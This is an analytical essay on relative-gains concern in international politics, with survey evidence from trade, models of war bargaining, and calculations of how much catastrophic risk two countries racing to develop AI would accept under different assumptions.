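When each country already held half the region, a cost of 20 was enough to make A sign, because B preferred keeping its half to a war. Here B has no half to lose, and its threat is believable until fighting costs it 65. This suggests that states will worry more about a rival's lead when they still have important questions to settle, such as who controls a newly discovered resource, than when their borders are settled and neither would gain by reopening them.

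Both states in Fearon's model would be better off if they both spent less on arms, and they can cooperate by limiting their military competition. But they can do so only up to a point, which Fearon calls the war constraint, because an agreement would not last if it left one of them better off attacking than keeping the peace.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, give a simple version of this comparison, with payoffs that match Fearon's. Each state has resources of 1 in every period and spends *a* of them on arms. The disputed issues are worth *v*, and the states share them equally in peacetime. Each period counts for a fraction *w* of the one before. The value of peace to a state is

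(1 − *a* + *v*/2)/(1 − *w*)

If there is a war, the loser gets nothing from then on. The winner gets all of the disputed issues, control of the loser's territory, worth *m*, and the full use of its own resources, because it no longer needs an army to deter anyone. It also pays a cost *c* in every period. If *p* is a state's chance of winning, war is worth

1 − *a* + *p*[*v* − *c* + *w*(1 + *m*)]/(1 − *w*)

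Peace lasts only if neither state can get more from attacking.

An invented example shows why arming can make this harder. Let *w* be 0.9, *v* and *m* both 0.5, and *c* 0.2. If the states spend a tenth of their resources on arms, peace is worth 11.5 to each, and a state will attack only if its chance of winning is above 64 percent. If they spend three tenths, peace is worth 9.5, and a chance above 53 percent is enough. The threshold falls because heavier spending makes peace worth less, while victory would end the spending.

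Fearon describes this as a feedback loop. State A arms to deter state B, but the spending lowers the value A gets from the status quo. A now has more to gain from attacking, so B needs more arms to deter it, and B's spending then has the same effect on B. This can happen even if neither state is mistaken about the other. In the standard account of the security dilemma, by contrast, states arm even though they are content with their territory, because they can't be sure that others are content too.

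A could also respond to an unequal treaty by signing it and arming. In the example where fighting costs 10 and B would lead by 15, A might spend 5 of the 10 points it gains on arms to offset a third of B's lead. It would still be 5 points better off than without the treaty. But B could match A's spending, and would still have 15 points left if A spent all 10. A can protect itself this way only if B holds back, which is one reason to combine a trade agreement with limits on arms.

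### When attack becomes easier

Bressler and colleagues extended Fearon's model to include what happens in wars, and concluded that making attacks easier does not always leave states worse off. They use "offensive advantage" to mean everything that helps an attacker apart from the quantity of arms, including technology, geography and military doctrine.

When defenders have a very large advantage, a small army is enough to deter attack, and states are best off. As attacking gets easier, states have to spend more on deterrence, and eventually peace breaks down. Beyond that point, states become better off as attacking gets even easier, because they put fewer resources into wars and the wars end sooner, but they are never as well off as in a lightly armed peace. The table illustrates this with the payoffs above and the same invented values of *v*, *m* and *w*.

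| Situation | Share of resources spent on arms | Cost of war | Average value to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly armed peace | 0.1 | none | 11.5 |
| Heavily armed peace | 0.4 | none | 8.5 |
| Long war between heavily armed states | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.85 |
| Quick war between lightly armed states | 0.1 | 0.2 | 9.15 |

Bressler and colleagues find historical parallels in the unification of China and Japan. Both countries went through long periods of war between rival states until new technology and better military organization made conquest easier. Qin Shi Huang conquered all of China in nine years and ended the Warring States period in 221 BC.

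But the average in the last row combines 17.4 for the winner of the quick war with 0.9 for the loser. A government can't count on winning, and a higher average may not console the people of a conquered country. Bressler and colleagues themselves urge caution. They note that federation would bring the benefits of unity without a war, and that leaders have often expected quick victories and got long wars, as Austria-Hungary did when it invaded Serbia in 1914 and Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980.

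Their model also shows that a low cost of fighting and concern about relative gains need not go together. A slightly larger army is most useful when neither attackers nor defenders have an advantage. When attackers have a very large advantage, striking first matters more than having a slightly larger army. Suppose that in the original example each point of lead added only 0.002 to a country's chance of winning, but whichever side attacked would win 70 percent of the time if the countries were level. If fighting cost 10, attacking would bring 60, compared with 50 for staying at peace. Either country would want to attack even without a lead, so A could not make itself safe by refusing an unequal treaty.

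So a rival's gains are most threatening when fighting would do little harm to the country that starts it and a lead has a large effect on who would win. Whether a lead in AI would have such an effect is a separate question. Governments may also misjudge that effect, and their beliefs about how much harm a war would do determine their choices. Each government has a reason to understate the harm it would suffer, because a rival will concede more to a country that seems ready to fight. If both do this, their combined demands may exceed what there is to divide, and they may end up in a war that neither wanted.

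### Is the debate misconceived?

Some scholars would discard the distinction between absolute and relative gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, drawing on the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, argues that every good worth fighting over is like the border between China and India in that states can divide it, but one gets more only if the other gets less. On this view, all gains are relative. The essay treats later benefits, such as better relations, as a dividend.

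The argument is right about the division itself, but states also have to decide whether to divide the good peacefully or fight over it. If two evenly matched countries fight over a region worth 100 and each loses 10 in the fighting, each can expect to end up with 40. If they split the region evenly without fighting, each gets 50. Both are 10 better off, although the region is no larger, because they avoid the losses from fighting. Without those losses, states would have much less reason to bargain. A trade treaty can also increase the total. The treaty that brings A 10 and B 25 creates 35 points, and A needs to weigh its 10 against whatever it might lose in the region.

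The essay's complaint that the two schools are arguing about assumptions is stronger. Wagner goes further, arguing that nobody can test a general approach to international politics against evidence. That may be true of neorealism and neoliberalism as broad outlooks, but Powell's argument is more specific. It implies that the same two states' willingness to accept unequal gains should rise and fall with how much harm they would suffer by fighting. If they still refused unequal deals after war between them had become far too harmful to be worth fighting, they would need another reason.

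The essay also criticizes the claim that institutions help states cooperate, because scholars often make it without explaining how. The examples above suggest that an institution might arrange the transfer of 2.5 points that makes the treaty safe for A, detect a hidden tariff before it produces a lead, or verify limits on arms so that B could not use its larger gain to outspend A. An institution that only encouraged the two countries to value cooperation would do little good, since in the example they already want the treaty's benefits and the obstacle is what B could do with its share.

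Powell's explanation is hard to test because nobody can observe how damaging a war would have been if it never happened. If researchers assume that war would have done little damage whenever a state refuses an unequal deal, and a lot whenever it accepts, the theory could fit any outcome, so it would predict nothing. To test it fairly, they have to estimate the damage from something other than the decision they want to explain, such as whether both states have nuclear forces that could survive a first strike.

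## Evidence from trade policy and surveys

Military alliances also indicate how likely two states are to fight, because allies seldom expect to attack each other. If states mind a partner's gains mainly because the partner might use them in a war, they should trade more freely with allies than with adversaries. Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, looked for this pattern in eighty years of trade beginning in 1905.

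Scholars had often explained the scarcity of free trade as the result of a prisoner's dilemma. Gowa and Mansfield thought this explanation left out the most important feature of trade under anarchy, its "security externality", meaning an effect on military power that buyers and sellers have no reason to consider. Trade frees resources that a partner can spend on weapons, which is dangerous if the partner is an adversary but welcome if it is an ally.

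They found that allies traded much more with each other than other countries did, and that alliances made more difference to trade when there were two great powers than when there were several. Powell's theory can explain this, but so can Grieco's, since he also expected *k* to be lower between allies. Other explanations involve neither theory. Countries that already trade heavily have a reason to defend each other. During the Cold War, the two main alliances also had different economic systems, which would have limited trade between them even if nobody had feared a war. Trade figures also don't show which country gained more.

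Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, noted that studies of alliances and trade had produced inconsistent results. His proposed explanation distinguishes defense pacts, in which states promise to fight for each other, from looser alliances, which may promise only neutrality or consultation.

### Japan as ally and competitor

In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), Michael Mastanduno examined how the United States responded in the late 1980s to Japan's industrial policy (government support for chosen industries). Japan was an ally but was catching up fast. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) quotes his conclusion that American policymaking showed "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" as trade policy became more protectionist.

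His cases were fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television, and Washington handled them differently. It reopened an agreement to develop the FSX fighter with Japan, and got a promised share of the production work and limits on the technology it would hand over. It threatened trade sanctions to make the Japanese government open its satellite purchases to foreign companies. When American electronics companies asked for public money to compete with Japan in high-definition television, the White House refused.

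Only the fighter case looks much like a state risking its own gain to limit its partner's. Selling more satellites would have benefited the United States whatever happened to Japan, and a government preoccupied with its technological lead would probably have paid for the television research. Lobbying may also explain part of the record. Companies that sell worldwide and face subsidized competitors often ask their governments to make access to the home market conditional on access abroad, and warning that the country is falling behind helps their case.

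Fear of war explains little here, because Japan was not going to attack the United States. To the extent that the US government cared about the gap, its concern supports Grieco's claim that *k* stays above zero even between allies. But it may have just wanted Americans to be richer. In some industries, early leaders earn high profits for years, so a country that cares only about its own income still has reason to take the lead from its competitors.

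Peter Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy: Security and Relative Economic Gains* (1996) argued that earlier studies had exaggerated how often states sought relative gains because they failed to separate policies meant to protect security from policies meant to increase prosperity. Liberman looked at Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second. In both cases, the countries traded extensively although they would soon be at war, and he concluded that relative economic gains are not very important when there are several great powers. The United States did cut off Japan's oil in 1941, but in response to Japanese conquests, not to how the two countries had divided the gains from trade.

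Liberman gave several reasons why security fears would seldom block trade after the Cold War. When alliances can shift, a state can't be confident that cutting trade with one country will make it safer. Trade between the countries that most threaten each other is also likely to produce small relative gains, and an economic conflict may make a potential enemy more hostile. These are good reasons not to cut trade, but the two historical cases don't show that continuing to trade was wise, since Britain may have underestimated what German industry would contribute to a war.

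His conclusion applies to a world with several great powers, and Gowa and Mansfield found that alliances affected trade most when there were only two, so the studies conflict less than they appear to. If the United States and China dominate the world as the United States and the Soviet Union once did, both studies suggest that security will matter more in their trade than it did in Britain's trade with Germany.

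### What a foreigner's job is worth

Governments usually have several motives at once. In a survey experiment, researchers can vary one feature of a trade deal and keep the rest the same. Grieco's formula, rearranged as

*U* = (1 + *k*)*V* − *kW*

shows what they need to look for. If *k* is above zero, a partner's gain counts against the deal even when one's own gain does not change.

Favoring one's own country is different from caring about relative gains. Mutz and Lee's *How Much Is One American Worth?* (2020), which reports experiments on representative samples of Americans and Canadians, distinguishes "ethnocentric valuation", which means giving a foreigner's job less weight than a compatriot's, from "moral exclusion", which means ignoring the foreigner altogether. Mutz and Lee expected both to be stronger among people who like competition and see trade as a competition. Someone who cares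 about relative gains goes further than either and counts a new job abroad as a loss.

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, tested for this negative weight. In December 2013, they described a trade policy to 2,350 people from a nationally representative American panel. In one version, the United States gained jobs and its partner lost them. In another, both countries gained jobs, and in a third, only the partner did. Average support on a four-point scale was 2.78 in one of the two versions where the United States gained jobs and 2.74 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents cared much more about American jobs, and only 22 percent supported a policy that would eliminate one American job and create 1,000 abroad.

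Two groups did prefer the partner to lose, though the average did not show it. One group was people with an above-median "social dominance orientation", a tendency to value hierarchy between groups over equality. The other was people who had said in an earlier survey that trade helps employment in one country and hurts it in the other, as about half of Americans did. The two traits were almost uncorrelated, and each affected support separately.

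These groups may have had different motives. Someone who values hierarchy may want the United States to be ahead for its own sake, which is close to valuing national standing. But someone who sees trade as a contest over a fixed number of jobs may care only about American jobs, and doubt that a policy that helps the partner could also help the United States. Respondents thought the United States gained more when its partner lost jobs, even though Mutz and Kim had kept the American gain the same. Some apparent concern for relative gains may therefore come from a mistaken belief about absolute gains.

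Mutz and Kim also recount an Eastern European folk tale in which God offers a peasant named Vladimir any wish, on the condition that his neighbor Ivan will get twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. If losing an eye is worth −1, his wish has a value of −1 + *k* under Grieco's formula, so he needs a *k* above 1 to prefer it to making no wish. In the trade experiment, even a tiny *k* should have been enough to make respondents favor the partner's loss, because they didn't have to give up any American jobs for it. On average, they showed no such preference.

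### Who the partner is

David Rousseau's 2002 study varied the partner instead. As Yeung and Quek describe it, he asked undergraduates at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. For each person, he chose the other country at random from Russia, China, Japan and Canada. Respondents were more likely to support the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

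Military threat can't fully explain this, since Russia had a vast nuclear arsenal and Japan was an ally. Respondents may have been thinking of economic competition, as American officials seem to have been a decade earlier. But because the partner gained more in every version, the answers don't show whether people objected to the unequal gains or to the country receiving them.

Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro had varied both in a 2001 study. Its twelve hypothetical scenarios differed in how the gains were divided, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Americans most supported trade restrictions when the United States lost ground to a rich enemy. A rich enemy has the means and a motive to spend its gains on weapons, so the finding supports Powell's explanation. It is also evidence against *k* being the same towards every country, though Grieco never claimed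 that it was.

Yeung and Quek suspected that Mutz and Kim had missed some concern for relative gains because their experiment involved harming the trading partner. People might have liked the American advantage but disliked putting foreigners out of work, and the two reactions could have cancelled out. In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, Yeung and Quek surveyed 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some respondents considered removing import limits, which would benefit both countries, and others considered imposing limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the partner's citizens. Half of each group also learned that the foreign gain or loss would be significantly greater than the American gain. The table shows average support on a scale from 0 to 6.

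| Proposed policy | Without the extra information | Told that the foreign gain or loss was greater |
|---|---|---|
| Remove limits on China (both gain) | 4.40 | 3.69 |
| Remove limits on "Country X" (both gain) | 4.89 | 4.59 |
| Impose limits on China (China loses) | 3.39 | 2.82 |
| Impose limits on "Country X" (Country X loses) | 3.38 | 2.58 |

In the first row, support fell by 0.71 when people learned that China would gain more. For the unnamed country, it fell by only 0.29, which could be due to chance. This is only suggestive evidence that Americans mind China's gains more than other countries' gains, because the difference between the two effects is 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.26. Many respondents disliked the unequal split, but average support for the deal with China stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

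The last two rows are harder to explain with Grieco's formula. A larger foreign loss puts the United States further ahead, so support should have risen, but it fell for both partners. When China was the partner, the share of written explanations that expressed concern for others rose by sixteen percentage points. In most of these, respondents said they did not want to harm foreigners. Mentions of retaliation did not increase, so fear of a wider trade war probably wasn't the main reason. Still, survey respondents lose nothing by being generous, whereas a government that gives up a profitable tariff has to answer to the industries that wanted it.

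### Fairness

Someone might also refuse an unequal deal because it seems unfair. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 for people who dislike inequality in either direction. With two parties, it gives

*U* = *V* − *α*(*W* − *V*) when the other party gets more

*U* = *V* − *β*(*V* − *W*) when the other party gets less

where *α* is the weight a person puts on being behind and *β* the weight on being ahead. If *α* is one half, a deal that brings 5 to one's own country and 10 to its partner is worth 2.5, exactly as it would be under Grieco's formula with a *k* of one half. Researchers who look only at deals that favor the partner therefore can't tell fairness from fear.

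Deals that hurt the partner can distinguish Grieco's formula from Fehr and Schmidt's. Suppose the United States gains 5 and its partner's loss rises from 5 to 10. With a *k* of one half, the value of the policy rises from 10 to 12.5 under Grieco's formula. With a *β* of one quarter, it falls from 2.5 to 1.25 under Fehr and Schmidt's. Yeung and Quek's respondents became less favorable as the partner's loss grew, although sympathy for the people losing out would have had the same effect as a dislike of inequality.

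Brutger and Rathbun (2021), in *Fair Share?*, found "asymmetric fairness" in a national survey experiment. Americans thought it especially unfair when the United States received less or gave up more than another country, and objected less when the other country came off worse. In the formula, Americans' *α* is larger than their *β*. This resembles Grieco's view that states mind falling behind more than they value getting ahead, but Brutger and Rathbun explain the asymmetry through moral judgment and do not assume that anyone fears an attack.

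A reanalysis of the same experiment, described in ProMarket's *How Race Shapes Americans' Views of Fairness and Trade* (2026), found this asymmetry in fairness judgments among white Americans but not among Black Americans, who considered trade policies that benefited both countries the fairest. The researchers attribute this to the groups' different experiences of inequality at home, which largely separate social networks reinforce. Only about 8 percent of the 2,674 white and Black respondents were Black, or a little over 200 people, so the estimate for this group is less certain. But if it is right, foreign threats can't explain the difference, because both groups face the same foreign powers.

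Support for relative gains also varies with what people mean by fairness. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) separates equality, or giving everyone the same, from equity, or rewarding people according to what they contribute. People who cared more about equality tended to support free trade and policies that increased joint gains, while those who cared more about equity tended to support protectionism and policies that maximized relative gains. These patterns held after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. An American who values equity and thinks the United States contributes most to the world economy might therefore consider a larger American share fair and be dissatisfied with an equal split.

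### From lost income to shared disaster

The trade evidence gives some reason to expect strong concern about relative gains in AI. China is much like the rich enemy in Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro's scenarios, since it has a large economy and is a military competitor of the United States, and AI has military uses. An American government would probably find it easier to win support for restricting AI exports to China than to Canada, whether voters feared an attack or disliked being overtaken.

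The amount of risk either country would accept is much harder to estimate. Yeung and Quek told respondents that foreign gains would be "significantly greater" without giving an amount, so their results can't be turned into a value of *k*. Even a precise estimate from trade might not apply to AI. A government that refuses an unequal trade deal gives up the income from it, but keeps what it already has and can usually negotiate again. Racing on AI risks a country's existing wealth, its citizens' lives, and the national standing its government may be racing to protect.

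The reluctance to harm foreigners may not carry over to AI either. Respondents reacted to losses presented as a direct result of the policy, but people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Voters who would oppose a tariff that was certain to hurt Chinese workers might still support an AI race that could kill those workers, especially if they thought China would race anyway.

Vladimir's wish also differs from a catastrophe, because it leaves him with one eye and Ivan with none. If the wish had blinded both men, no value of *k* would have made it attractive. None of these studies asked people or governments whether they would accept some chance of a catastrophe for both sides to get ahead or to avoid being left behind.

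## How much catastrophic risk each calculation accepts

If we know how much a state values each outcome, we can calculate its accepted risk, meaning the highest probability of catastrophe at which it still prefers racing to its alternative. Take a state that cares only about its own gains. Let catastrophe be worth 0 to it, careful development *u*(careful), and racing without a catastrophe *u*(racing). If racing leads to catastrophe with probability *p*, it is worth (1 − *p*) × *u*(racing) on average, so the state prefers it as long as

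*p* < 1 − *u*(careful)/*u*(racing)

A state that values proceeding carefully at 100 and racing successfully at 125 accepts up to a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. The risk it accepts depends on how large the gain from racing is relative to what it already has, because it would lose both in a catastrophe.

### What extra wealth is worth

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have, so doubling a country's income does not double *u*. The economist Charles Jones worked out what this implies for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He put the value of a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, six times what that person consumes in a year. The table sets today's consumption at 1 and the value of a year of life at 6, and shows three common assumptions about how that value rises with consumption, *c*. "Risk aversion" measures how quickly extra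 consumption loses its value.

| Assumption | Value of a year of life | Accepted risk if AI doubles consumption | Accepted risk if AI makes consumption infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (risk aversion of 1) | 6 + ln *c* | 10.4% | 100% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Risk aversion of 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 5.9% | 7.7% |

Under the logarithmic assumption, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of a year, so a large enough gain in consumption justifies any risk short of certain death. Jones found this unappealing. Under the other two assumptions, the value of a year cannot rise above 7 or 6.5, so people already at 6 have little left to gain.

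These figures assume that the country would otherwise stay as rich as it is now. In Jones's fuller model, the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI, and 1 percent of people die each year. Society faces the risk of extinction once, when it adopts the technology. He found the following accepted risks.

| What AI brings if there is no catastrophe | Nearly logarithmic | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
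|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption justifies only half the risk it did in the simpler table, because ordinary growth would eventually provide half the benefit anyway.

The accepted risk in the last row is much higher because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, do not lose value as people get richer. In Jones's model, halving the death rate makes the future a third more valuable, which would justify a 25 percent risk even if nobody became richer. Jones notes that the model treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people would consider extinction worse. Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise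 the accepted risk. It falls to 3.1 percent for a risk aversion of 2 if AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives. It rises above 90 percent if AI also halves the death rate, since future generations would live longer too.

The answer can also change abruptly with the yearly risk. In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Under the logarithmic assumption, society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a total risk of 33 percent. If the yearly chance were 2 percent, society should not use AI at all, because the expected loss of life would equal 12 percent of a year's consumption (2 percent of six years' worth), more than the 10 percent gain. With a risk aversion of 2 and a yearly chance of 1 percent, society should stop using AI after four and a half years, at a total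 risk of 4 percent.

The acceptable risk therefore depends on whose risk aversion the calculation uses. In slides from November 2025, Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse, which would put them closer to the logarithmic case. Poorer countries should also accept more risk. With a risk aversion of 2, a country with half of America's consumption per person values a year of life at 5. Doubling its consumption would raise that to 6, so it would accept a risk of 16.7 percent, compared with 7.7 percent for the United States. Two governments may therefore disagree about how much risk to accept even if neither minds being behind the other.

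### Racing compared with waiting

Jones compared having AI with not having it, but a country that develops AI carefully will usually still get it, only later. Suppose AI would halve the death rate either way, and developing it carefully would delay it by ten years. With the discounting in Jones's model, and again ignoring any increase in wealth, the accepted risk from racing is then 4.5 percent, down from 25 percent when the alternative is no AI.

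The economic gain may also be smaller than 10 percent growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links", the tasks that machines cannot yet do, will delay the large gains from AI. He adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because someone who uses AI to break one link, such as the financial system's software, can harm the whole chain. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports one of his illustrative calculations, in which replacing all cognitive labor raises GDP by 19 percent. If consumption rose by as much, immediately and permanently, the accepted risk would be between 2.4 and 2.8 percent under the three assumptions above. If careful development would bring the same gain ten years later, the benefit of racing would justify a risk of only about half a percent.

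Jones still thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, according to the Chinese version of his essay published by 冷眸 (2026) as *AI与我们的经济未来*. That version also discloses that Anthropic approached him when the essay was already in proofs, and that he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since June 30, 2026.

The same value of life can show how much a country should spend to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) started from the $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Safety spending that removes only part of the risk is worth less, so he ran simulations with a wide range of assumptions about how well it works. The best level of spending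 averaged more than 8 percent of GDP a year. Spending at least 1 percent was worthwhile in most cases, even with no weight on future generations, but not when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In a talk in May 2026, Jones said that spending $100 billion a year, or a third of 1 percent of American GDP, was easy to justify.

In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) similarly argues that the United States can afford to slow down, because its investment in AI amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth. Even if slowing down permanently reduced Americans' consumption by 4 percent, avoiding that loss would not justify a risk of catastrophe above about 0.7 percent.

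By this calculation, a rich country that cares only about its own welfare should accept a risk of a few percent at most, unless it expects AI to lengthen lives considerably or is unusually willing to take risks. But these calculations assume one decision-maker choosing for everyone. Jones acknowledged in the same talk that laboratories in a race ignore the risks they impose on others, and the same can be true of countries.

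### A game with two countries

Suppose countries A and B each choose between care and racing. If both are careful, there is no risk of catastrophe and each gets 100. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each gets 105. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, it gets 110 and the other gets 95. Each country that races adds an independent risk, *p*, of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0.

These numbers are favorable to racing. With a risk aversion of 2, a country would need two and a half times its present consumption to raise the value of life from 100 to 110, and with a risk aversion of 3, no increase in consumption would be enough.

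The table applies Grieco's formula, *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), to each outcome and multiplies by the chance of survival.

| Choices | Gains if they survive (A, B) | Chance of survival | A's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 100, 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Only A races | 110, 95 | 1 − *p* | (1 − *p*)(110 + 15*k*) |
| Both race | 105, 105 | (1 − *p*)² | 105(1 − *p*)² |
| Only B races | 95, 110 | 1 − *p* | (1 − *p*)(95 − 15*k*) |

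When both countries make the same choice, there is no gap between them and *k* drops out. So however much they care about relative gains, both would be better off if both were careful than if both raced once *p* exceeds 2.4 percent, because 105(1 − *p*)² is then below 100.

But each country chooses separately. A races as long as *p* is below 1 − 100/(110 + 15*k*) if B is careful, or below 1 − (95 − 15*k*)/105 if B races. The next table gives both limits.

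| *k* | Risk A accepts if B is careful | Risk A accepts if B races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 38.1% |

If the risk is below the limit in the middle column, each state does best by racing, whatever the other does. If it is above the limit in the right-hand column, each does best by taking care, whatever the other does. Between the two limits, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does best by matching the other's choice.

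At a *p* of 5 percent, two countries that care only about absolute gains are already in a prisoner's dilemma. A can get 104.5 by racing alone, compared with 100 if both are careful, but if both race, each gets about 95. Concern for relative gains widens the range of risks that produce this dilemma. With a *k* of 0, the range is 2.4 to 9.1 percent, and with a *k* of 2, it extends to 28.6 percent.

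At a *p* of 15 percent, two countries with a *k* of 0 would both be careful and have 100 each. With a *k* of 1, they would both race, face a combined 28 percent chance of catastrophe, and have an expected 76 each. Just below the limit for a *k* of 2, the combined chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. Neither country gets ahead by accepting this risk, since both are racing.

In the game, *p* is fixed, but real developers can choose how much speed to give up for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes this choice in its model of competing firms.

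### If the rival will race anyway

A government can also defend racing by arguing that its rival will expose everyone to the danger anyway. This argument does not depend on concern about relative gains, but its effect is easy to confuse with that of *k*.

In the game, B's decision to race multiplies the value of both of A's options by 1 − *p*, so the risk B creates cancels out of A's choice and only the risk A would add matters. When *k* is 0, A accepts an added risk of 9.5 percent if B races and 9.1 percent if B is careful, so expecting B to race makes almost no difference.

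The argument is much stronger when A's racing would add little danger. Suppose B's project already carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and A's would raise the total to 32 percent. If A holds back, it can expect 0.70 × 95, or 66.5, and if it races, it can expect 0.68 × 105, or 71.4. A will therefore race even with a *k* of 0. It may accept a 32 percent chance of catastrophe just because it thinks holding back would lower the risk by only 2 percentage points, though an outsider might blame an obsession with national standing.

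To isolate the effect of relative gains, we hold B's behavior and the risk that A adds constant while changing *k*. If B is racing, the most added risk A will accept then rises from 9.5 percent to 23.8 and 38.1 percent, as the table shows. A lower estimate of the danger A would add doesn't change these limits, but it makes it easier for A to stay below them.

A's estimate may also be too low. If B would have slowed down had A done so, or speeds up because A is racing, then A causes some of the risk it blames on B. If both governments reason this way, each will behave as the other expected.

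### Shared ruin as a tie

Because catastrophe leaves no gap between the two countries, it has a utility of 0 for any *k*. Being left behind has a utility of 95 − 15*k*, so once *k* exceeds about 6.3, A would rate it as worse than certain catastrophe.

Such a *k* is very large. A state with a *k* of 6.3 would give up $1 billion to make its rival lose about $1.2 billion. But the result is strange enough to cast doubt on how the formula handles catastrophe. With a *k* of 7, being left behind is worth −10, so A would race against a racing rival however dangerous racing was. If A couldn't race, it would prefer B's project destroying the world to being left behind, because its utility would be 0 instead of −10.

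The larger *k* is, the closer the formula comes to describing a zero-sum contest, in which one side's loss is always the other's gain, so both sides can't end up worse off. The costs of anarchy that Fearon analyzed could not arise in such a contest. Nor could the problem Jervis describes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, where anarchy encourages behavior that leaves everyone worse off than necessary. A government that really saw AI as a zero-sum contest would have to regard the ruin of both countries as a draw, no worse than both being safe and equally rich.

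For any finite *k*, however, Grieco's formula is not zero-sum. It adds to one country's utility whatever it subtracts from the other's because of the gap, so the two utilities always sum to *V* + *W*. Catastrophe reduces that sum from 200 to 0, so even two countries with a very high *k* would both prefer mutual care to mutual racing when *p* is above 2.4 percent, although neither may be willing to hold back alone.

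A realist would answer that no sensible state treats catastrophe as a tie. In Waltz's theory, standing is a means to survival, so a state that is destroyed along with its rival has failed completely. One way to account for this is to score catastrophe below zero. If *k* is 1 and catastrophe is worth −100 instead of 0, the risk A accepts against a careful rival falls from 20 percent to 11.1 percent. The risk above which both states would be better off holding back also falls, from 2.4 percent to about 1.2 percent. The trap therefore remains, but over a narrower range of risks.

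The reply works for a state whose *k* comes from fear, but less well for a proud leader who might prefer general ruin to humiliation. The formula may describe such a leader accurately, but realists can't use that leader's *k* to show that racing makes a country safer. To show that, they need to say what a rival would do with its lead and how much harm that would do, as Powell's approach requires.

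### When falling behind brings domination

Set *k* back to 0, so that A cares only about its own welfare, and suppose B is racing. If A holds back and there is no catastrophe, there is now an even chance that B uses its lead to dominate A. Domination is worth 40 to A, because its people survive but lose much of their wealth and freedom. Otherwise A gets 95 as before. Falling behind is then worth

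0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 95 = 67.5

If both countries race and survive, neither gains a lead and A gets 105. A therefore races as long as the risk it adds is below 1 − 67.5/105, or 35.7 percent. Without the threat of domination, the limit was 9.5 percent. If both countries added 35.7 percent, the total chance of catastrophe would be 59 percent.

The accepted risk depends heavily on how likely domination is, which depends on whether a country can turn a lead in AI into power over its rival.

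| Chance that falling behind leads to domination | Value of falling behind | Added risk A accepts if B races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 89.5 | 14.8% |
| 25% | 81.25 | 22.6% |
| 50% | 67.5 | 35.7% |
| 100% | 40 | 61.9% |

Even when domination is certain, A doesn't prefer certain catastrophe, because living under a rival is still worth something to it. Fear of domination can therefore justify very large risks without the odd result that a high *k* produces.

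A state with a *k* of about 1.8 and no fear of domination would also value falling behind at 67.5 and accept a risk of 35.7 percent against a racing rival. But the two states may behave differently towards a careful rival. The state with a *k* of 1.8 enjoys being ahead, so it races alone at risks of up to 27.3 percent. Unless it would profit from dominating B, the state that fears domination gets only 110 from racing alone, so it still races alone only at risks of up to 9.1 percent. Between 9.1 and 35.7 percent, two fearful states are in a stag hunt, and reliable evidence that each is being careful would be enough to stop both from racing. But if the winner could take everything the loser lost, racing alone would be worth 137.5 to the fearful state, and it would behave just like the one with a *k* of 1.8.

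Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, assume a still worse defeat. Their report proposes AI chips that could prove how their owners use them, and asks when two powers would keep an agreement that relied on such chips. Keeping it is worth 1, winning a race perhaps 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe 0. A state breaks the agreement if

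1.5 × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance of winning) > 1

With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, it would need a 74 percent chance of winning. If the chance of catastrophe is above one third, breaking the agreement is not worthwhile even for a state that is sure to win any race that both sides survive. (Aarne and Petrie give this limit as 1/1.5, or two thirds, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/1.5.)

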